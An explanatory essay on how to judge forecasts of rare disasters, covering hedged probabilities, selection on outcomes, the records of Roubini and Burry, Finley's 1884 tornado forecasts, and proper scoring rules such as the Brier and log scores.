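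Amalrik's date deserves little credit. He first intended to name 1980 because it was a round number, then changed it to 1984 when a friend suggested the year of George Orwell's novel. He later revised the timetable. The essay failed as a dated forecast, but it did well on specific, hard-to-guess points about where the Soviet state was weak, such as the order in which the republics would leave. Readers can credit the analysis without counting the forecast as a hit.

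### The 40% hedge

Market commentators can get the same flexibility without changing their wording. *A 40% Chance* (Elfenbein, 2018) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article on why so many of them give a 40% probability. Peter Tchir, a market strategist, explained that a forecaster who says 40% never has to admit being wrong. If the event happens, they can say they told everyone it could, and if it doesn't, they can say they never called it likely.

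The economist Nouriel Roubini became known as "Dr. Doom" for predicting the financial crisis of 2008. In 2010 he gave a 40% chance of a "double-dip" recession in the United States, a second downturn soon after the first. It did not happen. Roubini told a newspaper that he didn't remember the projection and took pride in sticking his neck out. He would not rule out having "committed the sin of the 40% rule", and added that everybody had.

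A 40% forecast is legitimate in itself. If Roubini's was accurate, a recession was less likely than not, and the fact that none came counts only slightly against him. A 40% forecast is also far better than Tetlock's example of a "distinct possibility", because others can test a set of such forecasts for calibration. If ten separate 40% calls are accurate and independent, the chance of one hit or none is below 5%. The hedge works because audiences hear one call at a time, and because the commentator can afterwards describe it as either a bold warning or a mere possibility.

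### A trend taken as proof of the collapse

In other cases people treat events that came before a predicted disaster as the disaster itself. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues, used a computer model called World3 to simulate population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In its standard run, growth continued into the twenty-first century and then gave way to a steep decline. Some runs with different assumptions avoided collapse.

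Gaya Herrington compared four of these scenarios with real-world data on ten variables in *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021). The two that fitted best both showed growth in industry and food halting within a decade or so, but only one ended in collapse. In the other, technological progress softened the decline. The standard run, which had fitted best in earlier comparisons, was no longer one of the two closest. Some headline writers nevertheless announced that society was on schedule to collapse.

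The data could not support that conclusion. Herrington noted that the differences between scenarios were often still small and that the scenarios diverged much more after 2020. Before then, all four mostly show growth. A path that rises and then crashes looks the same on the way up as one that rises and levels off, so a good match during the rise can't show which will follow. The match does have some value, because getting the growth years badly wrong would have made the model less credible. But the book is a warning of catastrophe because of the decline it describes, which had not yet been tested.

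Defenders of the book point out that its scenarios showed what would follow from given assumptions, and that its purpose was to encourage a change of course. This is a good answer to critics who say the book wrongly predicted disaster by 2000, but it is an equally good reason not to say that later data have proved the book right.

*Recalibration of Limits to Growth*, published in 2023 by Arjuna Nebel and colleagues, adjusted the model's parameters to fit recent data better. The new version still shows overshoot and collapse, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. Updating a model with new data is normal scientific practice, but it can also keep postponing a predicted turning point, because each additional year of growth moves the fitted peak later. A proper test would compare the decline predicted in the 2023 version with what happens, without refitting the model in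 the meantime.

### A date set once, ten years ahead

Peter Turchin, who applies mathematical models to history, kept his original date. In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, he wrote that the next decade was likely to bring growing political instability in the United States and western Europe. He cited stagnating wages, a widening gap between rich and poor, a surplus of graduates with advanced degrees and rising public debt. He also noted that American unrest had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, which suggested another peak around 2020. Large protests and riots took place across the United States in 2020, and a crowd stormed the Capitol in January 2021.

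Turchin's forecast is much better than those that were given their dates or meanings afterwards. He named the places, the direction of change and a time, and published his reasons ten years in advance. But "instability" could cover anything from more frequent demonstrations to civil war, and he did not say how large an increase would count. He also did not say how far from 2020 a peak could fall, or give a probability beyond "likely". Three earlier peaks are also weak evidence for a 50-year cycle.

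Turchin and Andrey Korotayev assessed the forecast themselves in 2020. They counted anti-government demonstrations and riots in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries, and found that both had risen dramatically during the decade. That answers part of the objection, since these are ordinary measures of unrest and the increase was large. But they chose the measures when the decade was nearly over. Without a threshold, a guess that unrest would rise had perhaps an even chance of being right in any one country. Increases in several countries are stronger evidence, but they are not independent successes, because the same financial crisis and its aftermath affected all of them.

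## What goes wrong when forecasters are judged only after a disaster

Few people check old forecasts in quiet years. After a disaster, journalists, investors and sometimes courts look for the people who predicted it. Statisticians call this selection on outcomes, because reviewers choose which cases to examine by how they turned out.

A journalist described one such search on WBAA (2012), an American public radio station. He had interviewed the Marxist economist Richard Wolff shortly before the 2008 financial crisis, and Wolff expected a deep crisis, a long stagnation and global chaos. The journalist did not ask other economists about this forecast, because of Wolff's politics. Days later the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and it became popular to "scour the past for apocalyptic predictions that had come true".

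Judging forecasters only after a disaster favours someone who predicts a crash every year over someone who always gives an accurate 5% chance of one. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, conclude that "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". The dilemma is that honest and skilful forecasters will often look bad after a disaster.

Forecasters may be prosecuted when a disaster strikes without a warning. An earthquake in the Italian city of L'Aquila killed 309 people in 2009. In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter over the lack of a warning, and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in November 2015 but upheld the official's sentence, which had been reduced to two years. Forecasters who fear such a trial have a reason to warn all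 the time.

### A forecaster who always exaggerates

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated cases. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, which accounts for one third of the variation, and luck, which accounts for the rest. Most outcomes are near 0, and large positive ones represent extreme events.

Three forecasters each give one number per case. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part of the outcome and states it. The uninformed forecaster always says 0, the overall average. The extremist also knows the predictable part but always adds 2.5 to it. Their score is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.

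| Forecaster | All cases | Most extreme 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect** | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| **Uninformed** | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| **Extremist** | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Across all cases, the extremist scores about ten times as badly as the perfect forecaster, but it has the best score of the three among the largest 5% of outcomes, those above 1.64.

This happens because an extreme outcome usually needs luck as well as a high predictable part. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part averages a third of that, or 0.67. The perfect forecaster is then 1.33 too low on average, while the extremist predicts 3.17 and is 1.17 too high. The extremist did not foresee the luck, but the usual exaggeration happened to be about the right size for cases in which luck was large.

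The effect weakens as events become more predictable. With an exaggeration of 2.5, the extremist wins on extreme outcomes only if luck makes up more than about 60% of the variation. A forecaster who exaggerates less can win even when luck makes up a smaller share. Lerch and colleagues expect the problem to be serious in economics and earthquake science, where forecasters can explain little of the variation in advance.

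They found a similar distortion in real data, using four statistical models that forecast American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. Over all quarters, a model that let its parameters change over time was the best for both. When they scored only the quarters with the weakest growth, about a tenth of the total, the simplest model scored best. When they scored only the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed, absurdly, to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter.

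### Sorting by forecast instead of by outcome

A reviewer can avoid this error by grouping cases according to what the forecaster said. In the simulation, when the perfect forecaster says 1, outcomes average 1, and the same holds for any other number. When the extremist says 3, outcomes average 0.5, showing that the forecaster exaggerates. This comparison tests calibration, and a forecaster who uses all the available information honestly will pass it.

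There is no such standard when cases are grouped by outcome. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's average forecast is 0.67, and nobody with the same information could have come closer without doing worse in other cases. So a gap between forecast and outcome in extreme cases is not evidence of a mistake.

The same applies to yes-or-no events, such as the crisis that one forecaster predicted with 90% confidence every January for 20 years. Only one of the 20 forecasts was correct, but someone who looks only at years with a crisis finds one correct forecast out of one.

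### Scores that give extra weight to extremes

A mistake about a crash does more harm than a mistake about an ordinary year, so reviewers have good reason to care most about extreme events. But if they score every year and count disaster years more heavily, they reward forecasters for overstating the risk. Lerch and colleagues explain why this happens even with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters normally expect to do best by stating their true probabilities. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a crash is 5%, and crash years count ten times as much as others. The forecaster's best answer is then about 34%, because 0.05 × 10 is 0.5, and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95) is 0.34. If quiet years count for nothing, the best answer is 100%.

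One remedy is to weight levels of severity instead of years. The forecaster states probabilities for a range of outcomes, such as the chance that output falls by more than 5%, by more than 6% and so on. For each severe level, the reviewer squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened, which gives the Brier score, and adds up the results. Quiet years count too, so a forecaster who predicts a severe fall every year is penalized each time none occurs. Lerch and colleagues applied this score to the simulation, counting only levels above 1.64. The perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the uninformed one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

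In Lerch and colleagues' simulated tests, the weighted score was generally no better than ordinary proper scores at telling good forecasts from bad ones. It also fails when the chosen level is more severe than anything that happened in the period, which is always true for catastrophes that have never happened. The best score then goes to whoever gave the disaster the lowest probability, even if that probability was far too low.

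Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious remedy for forecasters who give a single number instead of probabilities. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) supplied one. Taggart, who works at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, uses the example of a weather agency with two rainfall forecasting systems. System A is automated and cheap. System B's operators say it is better at forecasting heavy rain, and the agency will shut it down unless it proves better over the next year.

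If the agency compares the systems only in hours when at least 20 mm fell, B's staff can score better by exaggerating. Whenever heavy rain is possible, they can forecast the amount they would expect if it came. If the agency uses the hours in which either system forecast at least 20 mm, B's staff can gain by raising some lower forecasts to exactly 20 mm, so that hours in which they expect to beat A will count. If it uses only the hours in which A forecast at least 20 mm, B's staff can't gain by distorting their forecasts, but A's staff can avoid any comparison by always forecasting less than 20 mm. Grouping cases by forecast is therefore safe only if reviewers include every forecast and don't let forecasters decide which cases count.

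Taggart's method uses every hour and splits the squared error into two parts, one for light rain and one for heavy rain, with a threshold of 20 mm.

| Forecast | Rain that fell | Squared error | Part for heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 mm** | 15 mm | 25 | 0 |
| **25 mm** | 30 mm | 25 | 25 |
| **10 mm** | 30 mm | 400 | 100 |
| **30 mm** | 10 mm | 400 | 300 |

Errors that stay below the threshold don't count towards the heavy-rain part, and errors entirely above it count in full. A false alarm brings a large penalty, as the last row shows, so B's staff cannot gain by exaggerating. On average they score best by forecasting the amount they expect.

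### Are people who call extreme events correctly worse forecasters?

Denrell and Fang's *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) examines whether real people who make correct extreme predictions resemble the simulated extremist. It starts with a formal model, then reports two laboratory experiments and an analysis of professional forecasts.

In the model, the people who make extreme predictions tend to be those who overreact to signals. Suppose there is a crash in five years out of 100, and a warning sign appears before four of the five crashes but also in 19 of the 95 quiet years. A crash follows only 4 of the 23 signs, or 17%, so a careful forecaster who sees the sign still thinks a crash is unlikely. The people who correctly predicted a crash will therefore all be ones who overreacted to the sign. A forecaster who predicts a crash at every sign gets four of the five crashes right but is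 wrong in 20 years out of 100, while someone who never predicts a crash is wrong in five.

In the experiments, people whose wild predictions came true drew attention but were on average the worst predictors, according to an interview with Denrell (2013), *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*.

The professional forecasts came from a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists, which Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes as three years of quarterly forecasts for interest rates and inflation. The analyst who correctly predicted six extreme outcomes, more than anyone else, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts. Those who stayed closest to the conventional view were the most accurate.

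Denrell's best-known example is Sung Won Sohn, one of the few to predict high inflation when most forecasters expected it to be low. Sohn credited his forecast to a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters.

An unsigned review on Daily Speculations, a website for market traders, criticised the study partly because its forecasts covered only mid-2002 to mid-2005. Denrell and Fang counted a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast, a measure the reviewer had never seen. The definition is also generous, because when American short-term interest rates were around 1% in 2003, a forecast only 0.2 percentage points from the average would have counted as extreme.

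The reviewer added that chance alone would produce the main result, a correlation of 0.53 between extreme calls and average error. This is partly right. Anyone who often strays far from the average forecast will make more correct extreme calls and also larger errors, so it is risky to treat the result as a finding about forecasters' character. But Denrell and Fang's model relies on the same mechanism, and an audience choosing whom to believe faces the same problem whatever causes the errors.

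Average accuracy is also a flawed standard, because a forecaster can do well on it by staying close to the consensus, and consensus forecasts miss most recessions. The *Wall Street Journal* data show that conventional forecasters did better over three ordinary years, but not that they would have helped anyone before a crash.

### When a bold hit does show skill

A correct extreme call deserves more credit when events are predictable. If the warning sign in the example appeared in only one of the 95 quiet years, a crash would follow it four times out of five. Careful forecasters would then predict crashes too, so a correct call would no longer suggest that the forecaster overreacts. Denrell contrasts the Olympic 100 metres, which nobody wins by luck, with trading, where luck can make an unskilled person rich.

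Several correct bold predictions are better evidence of skill than one. Denrell says that even two are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill, but this depends on how common skill is. Suppose one forecaster in 100 has real insight and gets half of all bold predictions right, while the rest are right 5% of the time by luck. After one correct bold prediction, the chance that the forecaster has insight is about 9%. After two it is about 50%, and after three about 91%. These figures hold only if the forecaster made no other bold predictions, so a reviewer also needs to see the failures.

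Denrell also defends the American election forecaster Nate Silver, who correctly predicted the result in all 50 states in 2012. Denrell says many others expected much the same result, so Silver was being more precise, not bold.

### Nouriel Roubini

Roubini, an economist at New York University, is probably the best-known forecaster of the 2008 crisis. In September 2006 he told a conference at the International Monetary Fund that the chance of a world recession was 70%, a number he said he had pulled "just out of my nose". In February 2008, seven months before Lehman Brothers failed, he explained in a blog post how the world's financial system could collapse. The New Republic's *Prophet Motive*, a profile from 2009, describes both.

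Some economists thought Nouriel Roubini had simply kept predicting a recession until one came. Anirvan Banerji of the Economic Cycle Research Institute pointed out that American recessions since the Second World War had come about every five years, or with roughly a 20% chance each year. At that rate, a forecaster who predicts one every January has a 67% chance of being right at least once within five years and an 89% chance within ten. The economist Nariman Behravesh said Roubini had told the same gloomy story for ten years. "Eventually something was going to be right," he says in Crossing Wall Street's *The Prime of Mr. Nouriel Roubini*.

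This explains how Roubini could have been right about a recession, but not how he foresaw a collapse of the banking system, where his record is mixed. In March 2005 and February 2006 he expected a crisis to start when foreign central banks moved out of dollars, according to Crossing Wall Street's *Nouriel Roubini, the Prophet*. In *Foresights*, on his own website, he dates his prediction of a housing and mortgage bust to mid-2006. If that is right, he had found the correct cause more than two years before Lehman failed. Robert Shiller, who also warned of a housing bust, told The New Republic that luck plays some part in everything but that Roubini's broad approach suited a financial crisis.

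His forecasts that gave dates have done much worse. The first two in the table below come from The New Republic, and the other three from an article by Joe Keohane that skirchner quotes in *Roubini* (2011).

| Date | Forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **2004** | A coming recession would make the dollar crash | The crisis mostly strengthened the dollar |
| **September 2005** | Economic disaster was imminent after Hurricane Katrina | The recession came more than two years later |
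| **October 2008** | Governments would have to close the markets for a week or two | They did not |
| **January 2009** | Oil would stay below $40 all year | It ended the year just under $80 |
| **March 2009** | The S&P 500 would fall below 600 that year | It closed the year above 1,115 |

Roubini made the last three forecasts in the six months after the crash, when audiences had most reason to trust him. He predicted that things would get much worse, but oil and shares both rose sharply. In 2011 the *New York Times* columnist Joe Nocera still wrote that Roubini's "consistently bearish views have been consistently right". CEPR (2011), an American think tank, disagreed, recalling that in the autumn of 2008 Roubini had told reporters that trade was grinding to a halt because exporters could not get credit.

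Roubini's later warnings were harder to refute. He gave a 40% chance of a double-dip recession, and in June 2011 he also gave a one-in-three chance that several problems would combine into a "perfect storm" and stunt world growth from 2013 (Adam, 2011, *Roubini Says 'Perfect Storm' May Threaten Global Economy*). The world economy kept growing in 2013, but that is only slight evidence against a one-in-three forecast.

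He also repeatedly warned about the dollar. In his 2010 book, he argued that the United States was still due for a debt crisis and a run on the dollar. RealClearMarkets' *What Exactly Is Nouriel Roubini Good For?* (2010) said he would be right "Someday, definitely", and that he was clever enough not to name a date. By 2025 he was arguing that the dollar would remain dominant in the world economy. The list on his website includes the 2025 view but not the earlier warnings.

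*Foresights* lists only successes, and Keohane's article was meant to show how often Roubini was wrong. Both select forecasts by outcome, so neither can give Roubini's success ratio. Calculating it would require collecting all his predictions before their outcomes were known, and none of these sources did so.

### Michael Burry

Burry, an investor, became famous for a large bet against subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit. He stuck with it and made a fortune when they collapsed, as Michael Lewis described in *The Big Short*. *Folly of Forecasts, Big Short Edition* (2023) separates this bet from his public forecasts, since an interview or a tweet puts no money at risk and people usually forget it. It reports that Adam Khoo checked Burry's predictions since 2015 against the market and found that prices had mostly not followed them.

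He had some successes. In 2021 he called the stock market the greatest speculative bubble of all time, and that June he warned cryptocurrency investors of "the mother of all crashes". By late November 2022 the total value of cryptocurrencies had fallen from around $3 trillion to about $850 billion, and the S&P 500 was down 18% for the year, according to Fortune (2022). The crypto warning came about five months before prices peaked in November 2021, so an investor who sold in June would have missed the last part of the rise but avoided the crash.

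In 2022 he also predicted an "extended multiyear recession", but the American economy grew in both 2023 and 2024. On 31 January 2023, after shares had risen more than 6% in a month, he posted one word, "Sell" (Daniel, 2023). The S&P 500 rose almost 3% over the next two days and he deleted his account, according to Fortune (2023). On 30 March he wrote "I was wrong to say sell", and ETF Stream reported that he congratulated the investors who had bought instead.

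Pringle (2023) reported in *'The Big Short' investor Michael Burry is betting against both the S&P* that by August Burry was betting against the market again. According to The Wealth Advisor, both indexes rose, and so did the computer-chip shares he had also bet against.

Michael Burry's investment record looks much better than his forecasts. *Michael Burry vs SPY and QQQ* compared his fund's average yearly returns up to October 2023 with those of a fund that tracks the S&P 500. His fund returned 21% a year over five years, against 10% for the index fund, and 14% a year over ten years, against 12%. In the final year, his fund made less than 1%, while the index fund made 17%.

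Both records can be accurate, because an investor can profit while being wrong most of the time. A bet that costs $1 and pays $10 makes money on average if it succeeds more than one time in ten. Someone who wins three of twenty such bets spends $20 and gets back $30, but a forecaster who is right three times in twenty has a poor record. A fund may also bet on a fall to protect its other holdings, without expecting one. So Burry's returns are some evidence that he is a skilled investor, but not a reason to believe his forecasts of crashes.

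### The AI investment boom

The AI spending boom has brought both men back into the news. In August 2026 Burry said that the AI buildout was repeating 2008 (Moadel, 2026, *Michael Burry Says the AI Buildout Is Repeating 2008*). In October he said he hoped for a crash that would stop the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic from selling shares to the public (TechSpot, 2026, *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash*). Anthropic went ahead with its share sale on 19 November, the Associated Press reported.

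On 30 November, Michael Burry urged his followers to read an essay about AI companies' debts, but almost all his investments were in shares that would gain if prices rose, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Michael Burry Is Almost All Long*. Those investments are consistent with a warning about a risk, but harder to square with a forecast that a crash is close.

Roubini has moved the other way. *Foresights* says that he is "not 'Dr. Doom' or a perma-bear", and that in 2025 he rejected both pessimism about American growth and forecasts of a tariff-induced recession. He expected a technology-driven boom instead. According to 卜's *末日博士鲁比尼：AI并非泡沫* ("Dr. Doom Roubini: AI is not a bubble"), he told Bloomberg in early September 2026 that the rise in AI shares was part of a real investment boom, not a bubble. He also named risks, including a wider war with Iran, rising bond yields and a temporary fall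 in shares.

The press still calls Roubini "Dr. Doom". In July 2026, Ma's *'Dr. Doom' Nouriel Roubini says we're headed for universal basic income* reported that he expected AI to lead to a basic income for everyone or "some form of socialism", and that he considered this optimistic. In November, BigGo Finance's *'Dr. Doom' Roubini Turns Bearish on AI* (2026) reported his warning that American unemployment could reach 80% by 2050. That warning was for a scenario in which AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, so it won't be tested if growth stays near 2%.

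Journalists still introduce Burry and Roubini by what they got right in 2008, but that is weak evidence of whether to trust them on AI. Lerch and colleagues cite Tetlock's finding that the experts who received the most media attention tended to be less accurate. Because Burry and Roubini took opposite sides on AI, one of them was almost bound to look right twice. Burry will be credited with foreseeing two crashes if AI shares crash, and Roubini with predicting both the 2008 crash and the AI boom if the boom lasts.

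## Hit rate, false alarms and calibration

A fair assessment of a forecaster counts the quiet years as well as the disasters. For yes-or-no forecasts, a reviewer can count the hits, misses, false alarms and correctly forecast quiet years, then calculate a few ratios from the totals. The most obvious ratio is accuracy, the share of all forecasts that were correct. Meteorologists found in 1884 that accuracy is nearly useless for rare events.

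### Finley's tornado forecasts

That year John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began experimental tornado forecasts. Twice a day from March to May, he stated whether conditions were favourable for tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, counts "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado, as Finley did, and tallies all 2,803 forecasts.

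| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast a tornado** | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| **Forecast no tornado** | 23 misses | 2,680 correct quiet cases | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Four ratios follow from these counts.

| Ratio | Formula | Finley's result |
|---|---|---|
| **Hit rate** | hits ÷ (hits + misses) | 28 ÷ 51 = 55% |
| **Success ratio** | hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) | 28 ÷ 100 = 28% |
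| **False alarm rate** | false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct quiet cases) | 72 ÷ 2,752 = 2.6% |
| **Accuracy** | (hits + correct quiet cases) ÷ all cases | 2,708 ÷ 2,803 = 96.6% |

The false alarm rate is the share of quiet cases in which Finley raised an alarm. It can be tiny even when most alarms are false, and 72% of Finley's tornado forecasts were false alarms, according to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*. *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, calls the share of alarms that are false the "false alarm ratio", which is easy to confuse with the false alarm rate.

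Finley reported only the accuracy. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that anyone could have reached 98.2% by saying "no tornado" all 2,803 times. That strategy would have missed all 51 tornadoes. Gilbert thought Finley had committed a "serious fallacy" by treating forecasts of tornadoes and of no tornadoes as equally difficult.

Annual forecasts of a crisis have the same problem. If one crisis occurs in 20 years, a forecaster who predicts a crisis every January has an accuracy of 5%, and someone who says there will never be one has an accuracy of 95%, though neither forecast gives any information about when the crisis will come.

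Gilbert proposed subtracting the hits that luck would produce. Someone who assigned 100 tornado forecasts at random to the 2,803 cases would get about 1.8 hits, because tornadoes occurred in 1.8% of cases. Finley got 26.2 more. Gilbert also subtracted 1.8 from the 123 cases in which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, then divided the 26.2 by the result to get 0.22 out of a possible 1. The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the false alarm rate from the hit rate, which gives 0.52. Someone who knew the answer 52% of the time and guessed at random otherwise would have produced the same results as Finley.

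Both measures give zero to someone who always predicts a disaster and to someone who never does. Finley's two scores differ because false alarms lower Gilbert's measure more than Peirce's. If he had raised 144 false alarms instead of 72, his score would have fallen from 0.22 to 0.13 on Gilbert's measure, but only from 0.52 to 0.50 on Peirce's. Peirce's measure suits people who lose little from a false alarm, and Gilbert's suits people who lose more.

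Finley may also have done better than these figures suggest. He admitted that reports from more than 800 stations could not cover the districts fully, so some of his apparent false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose a method for predicting financial crises has a hit rate of 80% and raises a false alarm in 10% of quiet years. If crises happen in 2% of years, then 1,000 years contain 20 crises and 980 quiet years. The method predicts 16 of the crises and raises 98 false alarms. Only 16 of its 114 alarms are right, a success ratio of 14%.

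With h for the hit rate, f for the false alarm rate and b for the base rate, the success ratio is:

success ratio = hb ÷ (hb + f(1 − b))

The same method does much better when the event is more common, although nothing about the method has changed.

| Base rate | Crises in 1,000 years | Crises caught | False alarms | Success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| **2%** | 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
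| **5%** | 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| **12%** | 120 | 96 | 88 | 52% |

Catching more crises hardly improves the success ratio. With a base rate of 2%, even a method that caught every crisis would have a ratio of only 17%, because the 98 false alarms would remain. For half its alarms to be correct, the method would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 1.6%. Predicting rare disasters reliably therefore depends mainly on raising no alarm in almost every quiet year.

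Alarms with a success ratio of 14% can still be useful. After an alarm, the chance of a crisis is seven times the base rate, and after a year without an alarm it is about 0.5%. If a precaution costs less than 14% of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking after every alarm.

This sum is quicker with odds. The odds of a crisis before the alarm are 1 to 49, and the alarm multiplies them by h/f, which is 8, so they become 8 to 49. Finley's alarms multiplied the odds of a tornado by about 21, but the odds started at 51 to 2,752 and rose only to 28 to 72. CAWCR mistakenly puts the odds that one of his tornado forecasts was a hit at roughly 45 to 1. The figure of 45 is the odds of a tornado after he forecast one divided by the odds after he did not.

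### The Brier score and the log score

Two common scores use the stated probability itself instead of a yes or a no, and for both of them lower is better.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 90% forecast of a crisis scores 0.81 in a year without a crisis and 0.01 in a year with one. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores 2.30 in a year without a crisis, because the forecaster gave that outcome 10%, and 0.11 in a year with one. Lower scores are better on both measures.

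In the running example, one crisis occurs in 20 years. Three forecasters repeat the same probability every January.

| Forecaster | Hit rate | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always 90%** | 100% | 0.77 | 2.19 |
| **Always 5%** | 0% | 0.0475 | 0.20 |
| **Always 0%** | 0% | 0.05 | Infinite |

The hit rates count any forecast above 50% as a yes. The forecaster who says 90% therefore has a perfect hit rate, but a Brier score 16 times as bad as that of the forecaster who says 5%. The 90% forecaster's log score is also worse. It is based on the product of the probabilities the forecaster gave to the 20 outcomes, which is the chance the forecaster gave to this exact sequence of years. That chance is about 2% for the 5% forecaster and roughly one in ten billion billion for the 90% forecaster.

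Even the best possible forecaster, who knows that the true chance of a catastrophe is 5% a year, expects a Brier score of 0.0475 rather than 0. A score of exactly 0 requires every forecast to be 0% or 100% and correct, and *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) warns that it may be a sign of a serious error.

### Why both scores reward honesty

Both scores are strictly proper, which means that any answer other than the probability the forecaster believes gives a worse expected score. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a crisis is q and states p. The expected Brier score is then:

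q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which reflects how unpredictable the event is. The other part, (p − q)², is zero only when p equals q, so any departure from the honest answer adds the square of the difference to the expected penalty.

The expected log score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p equals q. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) prove the result for both scores in this way in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*.

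Some scores that look reasonable fail this test. If the Brier score used the plain gap instead of its square, a forecaster who believed a disaster had a 5% chance would expect a score of 0.095 for saying 5% and 0.05, which is better, for saying 0%. Every forecaster who thought a disaster less likely than not would get the best expected score by saying 0%. Seismologists had also ranked earthquake models with a score that treats forecasts as bets that share a common pot. Serafini and colleagues found that this score is generally not proper, and that the direction of its bias depends on which other forecasts are in the competition.

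Under a proper score, honest forecasts do best on average, but they don't do best in every record. If a crisis has a 5% chance of happening each year, there is a 36% chance that 20 years pass without one, and someone who always forecast 0% would then have a perfect score on both rules.

### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

In the early 1970s Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of Finley's forecasts, showed that the Brier score splits into three parts:

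Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, a reviewer groups the forecasts by stated probability.

- **Calibration error** compares the stated probability in each group with how often the event happened in that group. The reviewer squares the gaps and averages them, giving larger groups more weight.
- **Resolution** compares how often the event happened in each group with how often it happened overall, again as an average of squared gaps. More resolution improves the score.
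- **Uncertainty** is b(1 − b), where b is the overall frequency of the event. It is the same for every forecaster.

Resolution is easier to see with a fourth forecaster, who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe in four of the 20 years, including year 14, and a 1% chance in the other 16.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always 90%** | 0.7225 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.77 |
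| **Always 5%** | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| **Always 0%** | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| **25% in four years, 1% in the rest** | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0475 | 0.0376 |

Someone who always says 5% has perfect calibration but no resolution, because the forecast is the same in the crisis year as in every other year. That forecast is useful for estimating how many crises to expect over a century, but not for deciding when to take precautions. The fourth forecaster never thought a crisis likely, and so would have a hit rate of zero with a cut-off of 50%. But that forecaster knew something about timing, and the other three, including the one with a perfect hit rate, knew nothing about it.

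The split needs many forecasts in each group. If a forecaster states a slightly different probability every year for 20 years, each group contains only one forecast, so its observed frequency is either 0% or 100%. The forecaster then gets the maximum resolution, whatever the probabilities were.

### "Rare" and "never"

The Brier scores for always forecasting 5% and always forecasting 0% differ by only 0.0025. If the example covered 40 years instead of 20, still with one crisis, the two scores would be equal. Over more than 40 years, still with one crisis, the person who said it could never happen would have the better score.

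Serafini and colleagues show that a forecast of 0% gets a better Brier score on average than any forecast more than twice the true probability. The score uses squared differences, so on average the forecast closer to the true probability does better. If the true chance is 5%, a forecast of 12% is 7 points away and a forecast of 0% is only 5 points away. In their example, a published model put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 near the city at about 0.1% in the days before the L'Aquila earthquake. If that was the true probability, a forecaster who ruled one out would on average score better than one who said 0.3%.

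Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers this a reason to stop using the Brier score. If an event happens one time in ten, 25% is a reasonable forecast and 0% is a very bad one, but the Brier score rates 0% better on average. Jewson would replace it with a score based on the likelihood, the probability that the forecaster gave to the data, which amounts to the log score. This argument is convincing for forecasts of catastrophe, since people who hear "never" will not prepare. It is less convincing for general use, because the Brier score treats an error of ten percentage points as equally serious wherever it occurs, which is reasonable for many decisions.

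The log score separates small probabilities more clearly than the Brier score does. In the running example, someone who said 0.1% every year would have a Brier score of 0.0499, almost the same as for 0%. Their log score would be 0.35, compared with 0.20 for the 5% forecaster and infinity for 0%. But the infinite penalty means that one careless forecast of 0% outweighs decades of good forecasts. More generally, Serafini and colleagues note that measures based on the likelihood can depend too heavily on a few unlikely events.

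Some evaluators therefore cap the penalty by treating any probability below, say, 0.1% as 0.1% when the event happens. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper about training language models to forecast, proves that a log score with such a floor is no longer proper. With a floor of 0.1%, anyone who believes the chance is below about 0.27% gets the best expected score by stating 0%, because that forecast gets no penalty if the event doesn't happen and only the capped penalty if it does. A safer remedy is to forbid forecasts below 0.1%. People who believe the chance is lower then get their best expected score by stating 0.1%, the closest forecast allowed.

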